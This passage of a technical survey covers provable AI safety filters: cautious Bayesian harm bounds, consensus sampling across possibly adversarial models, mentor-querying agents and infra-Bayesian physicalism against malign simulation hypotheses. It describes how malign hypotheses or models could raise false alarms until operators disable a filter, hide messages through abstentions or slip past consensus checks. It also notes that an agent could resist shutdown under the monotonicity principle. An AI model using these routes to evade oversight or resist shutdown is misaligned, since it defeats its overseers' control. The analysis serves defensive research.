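The more general theorem allows data that depend on the past. It chooses the leading theories by the cautious imitator's rule, in which a smaller α admits more of them. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at all times and for every proposed action:

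true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the leading theories.

Suppose five theories give these estimates for one proposed action.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 1% |
| B | 0.300 | 2% |
| C | 0.080 | 10% |
| D | 0.019 | 40% |
| E | 0.001 | 100% |

The posterior-weighted average is about 2.9%. The cautious estimate depends on α. The last column applies if the true theory had a prior weight of 0.2.

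| α | Leading theories | Estimate of harm | Limit on the chance that the bound ever fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 1% | No guarantee |
| 0.1 | A, B | 2% | 50% |
| 0.05 | A, B, C | 10% | 25% |
| 0.009 | A, B, C, D | 40% | 4.5% |
| 0.0009 | All five | 100% | 0.45% |

If B is true, the real risk is 2%, and an estimate with better than 95% reliability is 20 times too high. If D is true and α is 0.1, the filter's risk estimate is 2% for an action that does harm 40% of the time.

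Bengio and colleagues also prove a cruder bound that needs no list of leading theories. The bound is the largest product of posterior weight and harm, here 0.008 for theory C, divided by δ times the true theory's prior weight. With δ at 5%, this gives 80%, twice the estimate from the list. The bound can easily exceed 100%, and then it provides no information.

An experiment tested the filters on a simulated agent that repeatedly chooses among ten options. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. A reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion that ends the run. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first. With α near 1, the filter seldom rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. A 95% guarantee requires α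 to be below about 0.00005, so the theorem applies only at the cautious end of the range.

In between, the cautious filter did about as well as one that used the plain posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Large values of α were also falsely reassuring, because the estimates were usually at least as high as the true risk overall but usually too low for actions with a 50% risk of explosion.

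The paper considers two theories that raise the same problem as BoMAI's memory cell, though it doesn't discuss simulated agents. The harm variable represents whether harm occurred in the first theory and whether somebody recorded harm in the second. If α is small enough, the filter uses both theories. It can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the first theory counts tampering as harm.

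### False alarms that nobody tests

Theory E in the example can block the action with only a thousandth of the posterior. A malign hypothesis could likewise block any action its agents dislike, or every action, until the operators give up and turn the filter off.

A hypothesis can trigger such an alarm with very few extra bits. Suppose malign hypotheses start 30 bits ahead of the true one and the designer wants a 99% guarantee. Then α has to be about 10^(−11). A copy of the leading hypothesis that is 36 bits longer still belongs to the set, and 36 bits is less than five characters of ordinary text. If 36 bits are enough to add the statement that a certain action is harmful, the copy can trigger the alarm without simulating a civilization. Bengio and colleagues list over-caution first among their open problems, because simple theories that classify harmless actions as harmful can fit any amount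 of data.

Evidence may never correct these alarms. When a filter rejects an action, nobody observes what it would have done, so a hypothesis that predicts harm only from rejected actions keeps its weight indefinitely. Designs that ask for help have less of this problem because a mentor sometimes takes the disputed action, which shows what it does. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a mentor for this reason. A mentor would not help against a hypothesis whose predicted harm is invisible or far in the future.

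Raising α removes alarms triggered by improbable theories, but it can also remove the true theory. If only malign theories remain in the set and they all predict that a harmful action is safe, the filter allows it.

A successor from July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues), drops the worst-case test. It proposes training a neural network to approximate the posterior itself. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the network to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with staying silent, and withholds it if the increase is above a threshold. This single estimate replaces the search for the most cautious theory, so a theory with a thousandth of the weight can no longer block many answers, and can't stop a harmful one even if the theory is honest.

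Their main theorem concerns the training process. Group all possible predictors by how far they are from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most

C × R,

where R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training and C is the most by which training can increase such a fraction. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated false reassurances. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

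This protects against a network that departs from the posterior. Christiano argues that the posterior itself may be malign. The paper briefly mentions this possibility, as "a posterior explaining the data through a hidden strategic actor", and replies that causing harm would still take a coordinated pattern of deviations. But these are deviations from the posterior, and a network that copied a malign posterior perfectly would have none. In the theorem, which predictors count as dangerous also depends on the posterior. The paper states that its guarantees are relative to the posterior and leaves open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

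### Sampling only what several models would produce

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) starts from k models instead of a prior over programs. It assumes that at least s of them are safe and that the rest may be adversarial. The paper addresses harm that nobody can detect by inspecting an output, such as a security flaw planted in a long program or a secret message hidden in a picture.

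The algorithm draws a candidate from a randomly chosen model and asks every model how probable that candidate was. It accepts the candidate with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If it rejects the candidate, it tries again, and after R rejections it abstains.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. One model produces a certain flawed program 90% of the time, while the other two each give it a probability of one in a million. Each round has about a 30% chance of drawing the flawed program, and the algorithm accepts it about once in 300,000 draws. The chance of outputting it in any one round is therefore one in a million, the same as if the round had simply sampled from a safe model. In general, the probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This bound holds for any definition of harm, and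 the algorithm can run without that definition or a list of which models are safe.

How often the algorithm abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models. To calculate overlap, take the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output, then add these up over all outputs. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, where R is the number of rounds. Getting this below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the upper bound on the algorithm's risk to 44 times the risk of the safe models.

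In a test with 30 picture prompts, one of three sources hid a 20-digit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would release such an image a third of the time, but the algorithm never released one. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. The hidden-message source was easy to defend against, since it gave probability one to its own image and zero to any other. Two honest language models may hardly overlap on long texts, because the number of ways to phrase an answer grows exponentially with its length.

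Kalai and colleagues address adversarial models that developers have already built, not hypotheses in a prior, but the problem has the same form. If s is 1 and R is 1, their algorithm gives each output the lowest probability that any model assigns it, and abstains with the remaining probability. The cautious imitator follows the same rule but asks a question instead of abstaining.

If most of the models are safe and their output distributions overlap, the others can't force the algorithm to abstain. Once at least s models are malign, they can force it to abstain by giving zero probability to everything a safe model would produce, because the s lowest probabilities for each of those outputs are then all zero. If the designer has overestimated the number of safe models, the algorithm can do something worse than abstain. For example, if s is still set to 2 but two of the three models are malign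 and always produce the same harmful output, the algorithm accepts that output with probability 1/2 in each round.

Even a small malign group has some influence. Its effect on a single answer is equivalent to choosing between R samples from the safe models and no answer at all, so it can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 3, that is two bits per answer, or up to 2,000 bits over a thousand answers.

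*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains with probability 1/2 when it has accepted no candidate. Otherwise, it takes the s rejected candidates that came closest to acceptance, ignores the s lowest probabilities the models assign to each, and returns the candidate that the remaining models rate most probable. With three models and s = 2, only each candidate's highest rating counts, so the variant could return a candidate that only a malign model favors.

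*Defense via Consensus* (2026) uses a minimum rule to try to stop a model from picking up a hidden trait from the models that generate its training data. In one test with two reference models, the rule abstained partway through or just after the name of an animal, because the models' lists of likely next words had nothing in common after the sampling software cut the unlikely words from both. Abstention can therefore happen without an adversary if ordinary engineering removes the overlap.

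### Asking when no similar case exists

The methods so far measure disagreement between hypotheses, but Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure how unfamiliar a situation is. They avoid Bayesian inference because it is usually too hard to compute, not because of malign hypotheses.

In Plaut and colleagues' model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of surviving the whole run. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. They assume that knowledge transfers between similar situations. If the mentor took an action in situation x′, then in situation x that action's probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's own choice in x by at most L × ‖x − x′‖, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance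 between the two situations and L is a constant.

This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 has 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action out of two, and a wrong action in the middle of a section carries a risk of one in 20,000. If the agent faces a million random points and asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices with an average risk of one in 40,000, so its chance of survival is about 0.001%. The mentor would certainly have survived. In general, an agent that asks about a vanishing fraction of steps is almost sure to fail in the worst case.

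The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to come from a class that an ordinary learner could master if mistakes were harmless. The agent runs such a learner to propose an action, then looks for an earlier, similar situation in which the mentor took that action. It acts if it finds one and asks for help otherwise. The learner rarely proposes a wrong action, and the check limits the harm when it does. As the run gets longer, the total extra risk and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero.

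The 2025 paper extends this to agents that seek reward in environments that never restart. It compares the agent with a mentor who started at the same place and followed a separate path, so an early disaster still counts against the agent. Kosoy's earlier bound covered only a finite number of states. The drawback of the 2025 result is that the number of questions the agent asks depends strongly on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million steps, the number is on the order of 32,000 when n is 1 and 530,000 when n is 10, ignoring constants.

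These bounds are much less sensitive to the number of malign hypotheses. Programs of up to 1,000 bits can compute at most about 2^1,001 policies, but the bounds depend on the learning difficulty of this class of policies, which is at most about 1,001. In Christiano's example, malign hypotheses took turns disagreeing, and each used up a question. Here the agent doesn't have to ask about every disagreement, because a wrong action with a close precedent is nearly safe. Computation remains an obstacle because the 2024 algorithm keeps a separate weight for every policy in a finite approximation of the class.

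A malign policy could still do damage where the assumption fails because two situations look alike to the agent but differ in how dangerous an action is. For example, sending a file may be harmless with one address and disastrous with another that differs by a single character. Plaut and colleagues reply to such worries that a good description of the situation would place the two cases far apart, and that the agent needs only a way to detect unfamiliar cases, not the description itself. But if the detector missed the changed character, the agent would send the file without asking.

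## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the advantage of simulation hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism allows a single hypothesis to leave part of the world undescribed, and the agent plans for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. A pessimistic agent, by contrast, plans for the worst of several complete hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) added the idea that an agent's hypotheses should describe a universe and the programs running in it, rather than the agent's own stream of observations. Kosoy argues informally that this change removes the main advantage of simulation hypotheses, but no one has yet proved that a physicalist agent resists malign hypotheses.

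### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

An ordinary hypothesis is a probability distribution over everything the learner might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a convex set of these distributions, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members. The learner scores each plan by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and picks the plan with the highest score.

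In the general form of such a belief, an infradistribution, each element has a probabilistic part and also a fixed offset (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). The offset tracks reward in outcomes that the observations have since ruled out, which lets the learner update on new information without abandoning a plan it had good reason to adopt.

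Suppose a learner sees a stream of bits in which each even-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.9, whatever came before, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule it knows. It can bet on any bit, gaining 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, or decline. Its hypothesis contains every distribution that obeys the rule for even bits. A bet on 1 at an even position has an expected gain of 0.8 under all of them. At an odd position, any bet is certain to lose under some distribution in the set, so the learner declines. Its expected gain is 0.8 per pair of bits, even if an adversary chooses the odd ones.

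One might instead average over the set and treat the odd bits as fair coin tosses. But in the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy explained that a wrong assumption about the odd bits can stop a Bayesian learner from learning the even ones.

| Hypothesis | Even bits | Odd bits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 with probability 0.9 | Fair coin |
| B | Fair coin | 1 with probability 0.9 |

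In reality, the even bits behave as A predicts and the odd bits are always 1. A gains an average of 0.53 bits of evidence over B at each even position, but B gains 0.85 over A at each odd one. After 100 pairs, B leads by about 32 bits, which is odds of several billion to one. The learner now treats the even bits as coin tosses, although A described them correctly from the start. If A made no prediction about the odd bits, they could not count against it.

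This makes realizability a weaker assumption, as in Kosoy's work on hypotheses that predict sets of outcomes. The true environment only has to belong to the set of at least one hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy (2025) note in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that several hypotheses can be true at once. For a household robot, one might describe the objects it handles and another the people around it.

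The guarantee is only as strong as the hypothesis behind it. A hypothesis that leaves everything open is always true but guarantees nothing better than the worst possible outcome. Partial hypotheses don't exclude simulators either, because a program that contains simulators can also leave part of the world open.

### The cost of a bridge rule

The laws of physics describe particles and fields, not the pixels a predictor receives. If the predictor's hypotheses are about its own input stream, the correct one needs both the laws and a bridge rule, which locates the predictor in the universe and translates the physical state there into its observations. Kosoy and Appel call such a predictor Cartesian, because it treats the boundary between itself and the world as basic. They think the bridge rule probably takes more bits to specify than the laws of physics.

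Simulators can offer a shorter rule, since they choose where to write their copy of the input stream, perhaps in their counterpart of electron spins. Kosoy told Filan that this might save 100 bits. The honest hypothesis has to specify the predictor's location as an arbitrary fact, whereas the simulators put the same observations in an easily specified place because they want to attack this predictor.

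Cartesian predictors also have trouble when no simulators are involved. If somebody throws a towel over the predictor's camera, every pixel turns black. "All pixels are black" is a very short description, so a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change when that happens is only slightly longer than ordinary physics. The same event is extremely complicated to describe in terms of particles, and a physicist would dismiss the idea that it affects the laws of physics.

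Kosoy and Appel consider the objection that these extra bits hardly matter, since a Solomonoff predictor learns them after few mistakes. They reply that it may take a lot of data to tell apart the few hypotheses that predict well. If a malign hypothesis is 500 bits shorter than the honest one, a learner that defers would need an extremely low threshold to include the honest one. For practical learners, the amount of data needed can also grow much faster than the number of bits. For example, finding an n-bit password by trial and error can take about 2^n attempts.

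Kosoy had earlier proposed a prior that makes complicated bridge rules less costly. Physicalism aims to do away with bridge rules altogether.

### What it means for a universe to run a program

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and mathematics. The physical part is a set of possible states or histories of the universe, which each hypothesis can describe in its own terms, such as tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields. The mathematical part is a set of "computational universes", each of which lists an output for every program under consideration. Only one list is correct, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know which.

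The two parts depend on each other. For example, someone about to run a long calculation doesn't know the answer or what number will appear on the screen, but knows that the number will match the answer.

The bridge transform takes a belief of this kind and determines which programs the universe is running. Kosoy's informal test is to imagine the program giving a different output. If the physical universe would then look different, it is running the program; otherwise, it need not be.

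Suppose a toy universe contains one agent, who is in a room and raises its left or right hand. The program Red computes which hand the agent raises if the agent sees a red room, and Green computes which hand it raises if it sees a green one. Each program has two possible outputs, so there are four computational universes.

| Computational universe | Red's output | Green's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left |
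| 2 | Left | Right |
| 3 | Right | Left |
| 4 | Right | Right |

Under one hypothesis the room is red, so the raised hand always matches Red's output. If the right hand goes up, only universes 3 and 4 are possible. Red's output is the same in both, so the toy universe is running Red. Green's output differs between them, but the same hand goes up in both, so the toy universe need not be running Green. Under the hypothesis that the room is green, the two programs swap roles.

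The transform's output concerns triples (y, α, x), where x is the physical state, y is a computational universe, and α is a set of computational universes that includes y and that the physical state does not distinguish. A program is running if every member of α gives it the same output. The transform tests a triple by replacing y with each other member of α and checking that the original hypothesis still allows the result.

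In one triple, y is universe 4, the right hand is up, and α contains universes 3 and 4. This triple passes because replacing 4 with 3 gives a combination that the hypothesis allows. If α instead contained all four universes, which would mean Red was not running, the triple would fail, because replacing 4 with 1 would give a raised right hand when Red's output is "left", which the hypothesis forbids.

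With probabilities, the transform works on measures over triples whose total may be less than one. For each function s from computational universes to computational universes, it applies s to the measure, drops any part where the new universe lies outside α, and then ignores α. A measure belongs to the output if what remains belongs to the original hypothesis for every s.

A universe can also run a program with some probability. Suppose the right hand goes up 90% of the time if Red's output is "right" and 20% of the time if it is "left". Kosoy and Appel prove that, for a single program with two outputs, the lowest probability that the program is running equals the total variation distance between the distributions over what happens given each output. Here the distance is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the universe runs Red with a probability of at least 0.7.

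When a reader asked whether ordinary probability theory would be enough, Kosoy answered that the transform would then break down and more or less count every program as running. For instance, if the agent is certain that 2 + 2 is 4, there is no other output to compare, so the universe counts as running the calculation. The test requires uncertainty without probabilities, which an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can express.

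### Tracing a simulation hypothesis

A physicalist agent locates itself by looking for its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. If a hypothesis implies that the universe runs this code on a certain history, it predicts that the agent will experience that history, so it doesn't need instructions for finding the camera that supplies the agent's observations.

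Suppose the agent has experienced a history h and will see a red room tomorrow. Under the honest hypothesis, our universe runs the agent's code on h today and on h followed by "red" tomorrow. Under the malign hypothesis, simulators in another universe run the same code on h today and on h followed by "green" tomorrow, and store its output in a memory cell. The transform finds the agent in both universes, because whether the agent raises its hand in ours and what the memory cell holds in theirs both depend on the code's output.

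The transform therefore leaves the malign hypothesis in place. What changes is the relative length of the two hypotheses, as these invented figures show.

| | Honest hypothesis | Simulation hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1,000 bits | 1,050 bits |
| Bridge rule | 400 bits | 100 bits |
| Total for a Cartesian predictor | 1,400 bits | 1,150 bits |
| Total for a physicalist agent | 1,000 bits | 1,050 bits |

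The Cartesian predictor favors the simulation hypothesis by 2^250 to 1, while the physicalist agent favors the honest hypothesis by 2^50 to 1. But if the simulators' universe took only 950 bits to describe, the physicalist agent would favor the simulation hypothesis by 2^50 to 1. The framework doesn't require a universe with simulators to be more complex than ours.

Kosoy and Appel accept that simulators can still attack a physicalist agent. They argue only that malign hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one, which should make "consensus" methods workable. The gain could be large, because the worst-case bound on how many questions Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator asks grows sixteenfold with each bit of advantage that malign hypotheses have over the true one.

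Xu argued that simulators have an advantage because they can concentrate on the few predictors that guide important decisions. Infra-Bayesian physicalism seems to weaken this advantage too. For a physicalist agent, a universe either runs the agent's code on a given history or doesn't, and the number of copies makes no difference. A hypothesis in which the agent is not simulated is therefore not penalized for the many other things its universe contains. The choice of universal machine could still favor simulation hypotheses.

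A universe that runs every possible program would be very short to describe and would contain the agent in every situation. Kosoy and Appel reply that the hypothesis of such a universe has little influence on decisions, because if everything happens whatever the agent does, no choice looks better than another. They concede that someone could construct goals for which this answer fails, but they consider such goals contrived.

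The agent chooses its whole policy in advance. It scores each policy by its worst-case expected loss under each hypothesis, weighted by the hypothesis's prior. It counts a run as its own only if the universe has also run its code on every earlier part of the history. Without this condition, anyone could start a copy with false memories, and the agent could never trust its own memories. But simulators can meet the condition by running the agent from its first observation onward.

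### What the theorems cover

Kosoy and Appel prove that the transform exists for every hypothesis over finite sets and preserves the original belief about programs and physics. Making a hypothesis more precise, or describing its physical states in finer detail, never makes the transform's output less precise. They also prove that ordinary Cartesian hypotheses have physicalist versions under which a selfish agent values each policy the same as before, as long as the agent's computer is not running copies of the agent.

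These results show that the definitions fit together, but they don't compare the weights of honest and malign hypotheses. Such a comparison would need a specific simplicity prior, which the 2021 post leaves for later work. Kosoy told Filan that one could adapt the Solomonoff construction by giving its programs access to an unspecified source of answers, which would stand for everything a hypothesis leaves open.

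The missing prior matters because a hypothesis still has to connect physics to programs. Filan asked how hard it is to specify this connection. Kosoy replied that the prior would include all kinds of connections, or none, and that evidence would favor the right ones. But nobody has shown how many bits the right one takes. If a hypothesis had to describe how a particular chip in a data center computes the agent's code, that description would in effect be a bridge rule. Simulators might again have a shorter rule, since they can choose the machine that runs the code.

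The honest hypothesis also has to describe a quantum universe, whereas the original framework uses classical states. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* outlines a way to do this but calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

A Solomonoff predictor has trouble discovering physicalism by itself, even though its prior includes every computable way of predicting, because a physicalist hypothesis refers to the agent's source code. The ideal Solomonoff agent is uncomputable, so its code would be infinitely long. Kosoy suggested that an agent with a sufficiently powerful computer might be able to run a short version of itself and so become a physicalist without being designed as one. If so, Christiano's argument may overstate the danger even for some ordinary designs.

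Kosoy also conjectured an agreement theorem. Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree about a probability. A Cartesian AI and its user don't have the same prior, because each one's hypotheses are about its own observations. The AI might therefore conclude that it is in a simulation while its user has no reason to agree. Physicalist agents in the same universe could share a prior, which Kosoy expects would prevent such disagreements. In that case, the AI would accept a simulation hypothesis only if its user should accept it too.

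Two agents might disagree, however, about which programs are running. If a hypothesis assumes that a program's output is 5, the transform counts the program as running even when no machine has computed that output. Whether a program is running therefore seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the agent's knowledge is a physical record of the output, so another agent who knows what the first has learned should agree that the fact is present in the universe. They left a formal treatment for later.

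Several readers of the 2021 post wrote that they could not judge it because of the mathematics. Kosoy and Appel now direct newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead of their own first posts.

### The monotonicity principle

In the toy universe, α can also consist of universe 4 alone. This triple, in which both Red and Green are running, passes the test because α has no other member that could replace universe 4. The transform can therefore establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel explain this by saying that a closer look at the physical world might always reveal more programs, perhaps in an unknown process underneath the quantum fields.

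If an agent plans for the worst case, a preference that some program not run has no effect on what it does. Suppose it assigns a loss of 1 if Green runs and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can never rule out that Green is running, so the worst-case loss is 1 whatever it does. Kosoy and Appel prove that any loss function has the same effect as one in which running more programs never increases the loss. They call this the monotonicity principle. For an agent that cares only about its experiences of red and green rooms, having both must be at least as good as having one, and having neither must be the worst outcome.

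The consequences are hard to accept. The destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world, however much suffering it contains, never makes things worse. A selfish agent never objects to more copies of itself and regards its own death as the worst outcome, which could make it resist being shut down.

One reader asked how the framework could describe people, who easily imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy replied, "The short answer is, I don't know," and offered four possibilities. People may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution gave them no reason to be. The formalism may be wrong. A preference for not existing may be a belief about what follows death, since an agent can never be sure what that is. The last possibility is to accept the monotonicity principle. Another reader defended the principle, arguing that evolution gave people an intense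 aversion to suffering as a crude way to keep them alive, and that this aversion might not survive reflection. About a year later, Kosoy still called monotonicity the strongest objection to the formalism.

Kosoy and Appel argue that the practical damage might be small. An AI that pursued a monotone version of its user's values would choose wrongly if its only options were destruction and something worse, but by then something would already have gone badly wrong. It might also create separate worlds for different users without noticing that Alice's world contained atrocities against a copy of Bob. Kosoy and Appel think such cases are unusual, but warn that they could have missed others.

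In April 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presented a new version of the transform that removes the principle, with mathematics by Kosoy. The new version starts from the triples with the largest sets α, so a program counts as running only when the hypothesis requires it. In the toy universe, it keeps the triple with universes 3 and 4 and drops the one with universe 4 alone. The agent can then conclude that Green is not running, and its goals can include preventing a program from running.

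A footnote in the post acknowledges a drawback of the new transform. If there is one program with two possible outputs, and the physical universe has only one possible state, an agent that knows nothing about the program concludes that it is definitely not running, because the program's output makes no physical difference. If the agent then assumes that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running. The more precise hypothesis leads to a conclusion that the vaguer one ruled out, which could not happen with the original transform. Kosoy and Appel considered a very similar repair in 2021, called it "cheap", and expected it to interfere with learning. The 2025 post does not resolve this concern, and it names the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap.

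### Regret bounds in 2025 and 2026

Infra-Bayesian learning without physicalism has made more progress. Appel and Kosoy study a learner that repeatedly chooses an action and observes an outcome. Each hypothesis assigns a convex set of distributions to each action, and an adversary may choose any member of the set, taking the past into account. The regret after T rounds is

T × V − (expected total reward),

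where V is the best worst-case reward per round that a learner who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. If several hypotheses are true, a learner with low regret does about as well as the most favorable of them promises, or better.

They characterize the classes of hypotheses for which regret over T rounds can grow no faster than some power of T below 1. For a standard kind of reinforcement learning with finitely many states, they lower the growth rate from T^(2/3) to √T. Over a million rounds, that is a reduction from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring other factors. Their algorithm needs too much computation to be practical.

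*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with the same growth rate for a special case. Actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome of an action by linear equations. The learner keeps a rough estimate of which average outcomes are possible and picks the action that looks best in the worst case. It repeats that action until the results differ too much from the estimate, then enlarges the estimate to fit them. Each revision at least doubles a measure of the estimate's size, so the number of revisions grows only logarithmically with T. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a bound of T^(2/3), mostly by themselves, before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.

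Small changes make the problem intractable. It becomes NP-hard if the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart) instead of a ball, or if the actions fill a general shape with flat faces. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best action is easy once the learner knows the true hypothesis, but learning is still computationally hard.

These results don't settle whether physicalism works against simulators. Both papers use Cartesian learners, with fixed actions and observations and no bridge transform. Like the Solomonoff prior's error guarantee, their bounds limit the total harm but not the harm from any single round. The true hypothesis also offers the same guaranteed reward in every round, so no mistake can ruin later rounds, but simulators would aim for such a mistake.

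As of late 2026, there appears to be no published regret bound for a physicalist agent. In the 2022 interview, Kosoy described one that seemed provable: if an experiment can reveal, with little loss to the agent, which universe it is in, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start. Such a bound would not cover competent simulators, who can make any experiment give the right result until they decide to deceive. A more recent, tentative definition of learning for physicalist agents covers mathematical facts but leaves out hypotheses about the physical universe, because testing those can do irreversible harm. An agent that learns only in this sense would plan using whatever weights its prior gave to our universe and the simulators' universe.
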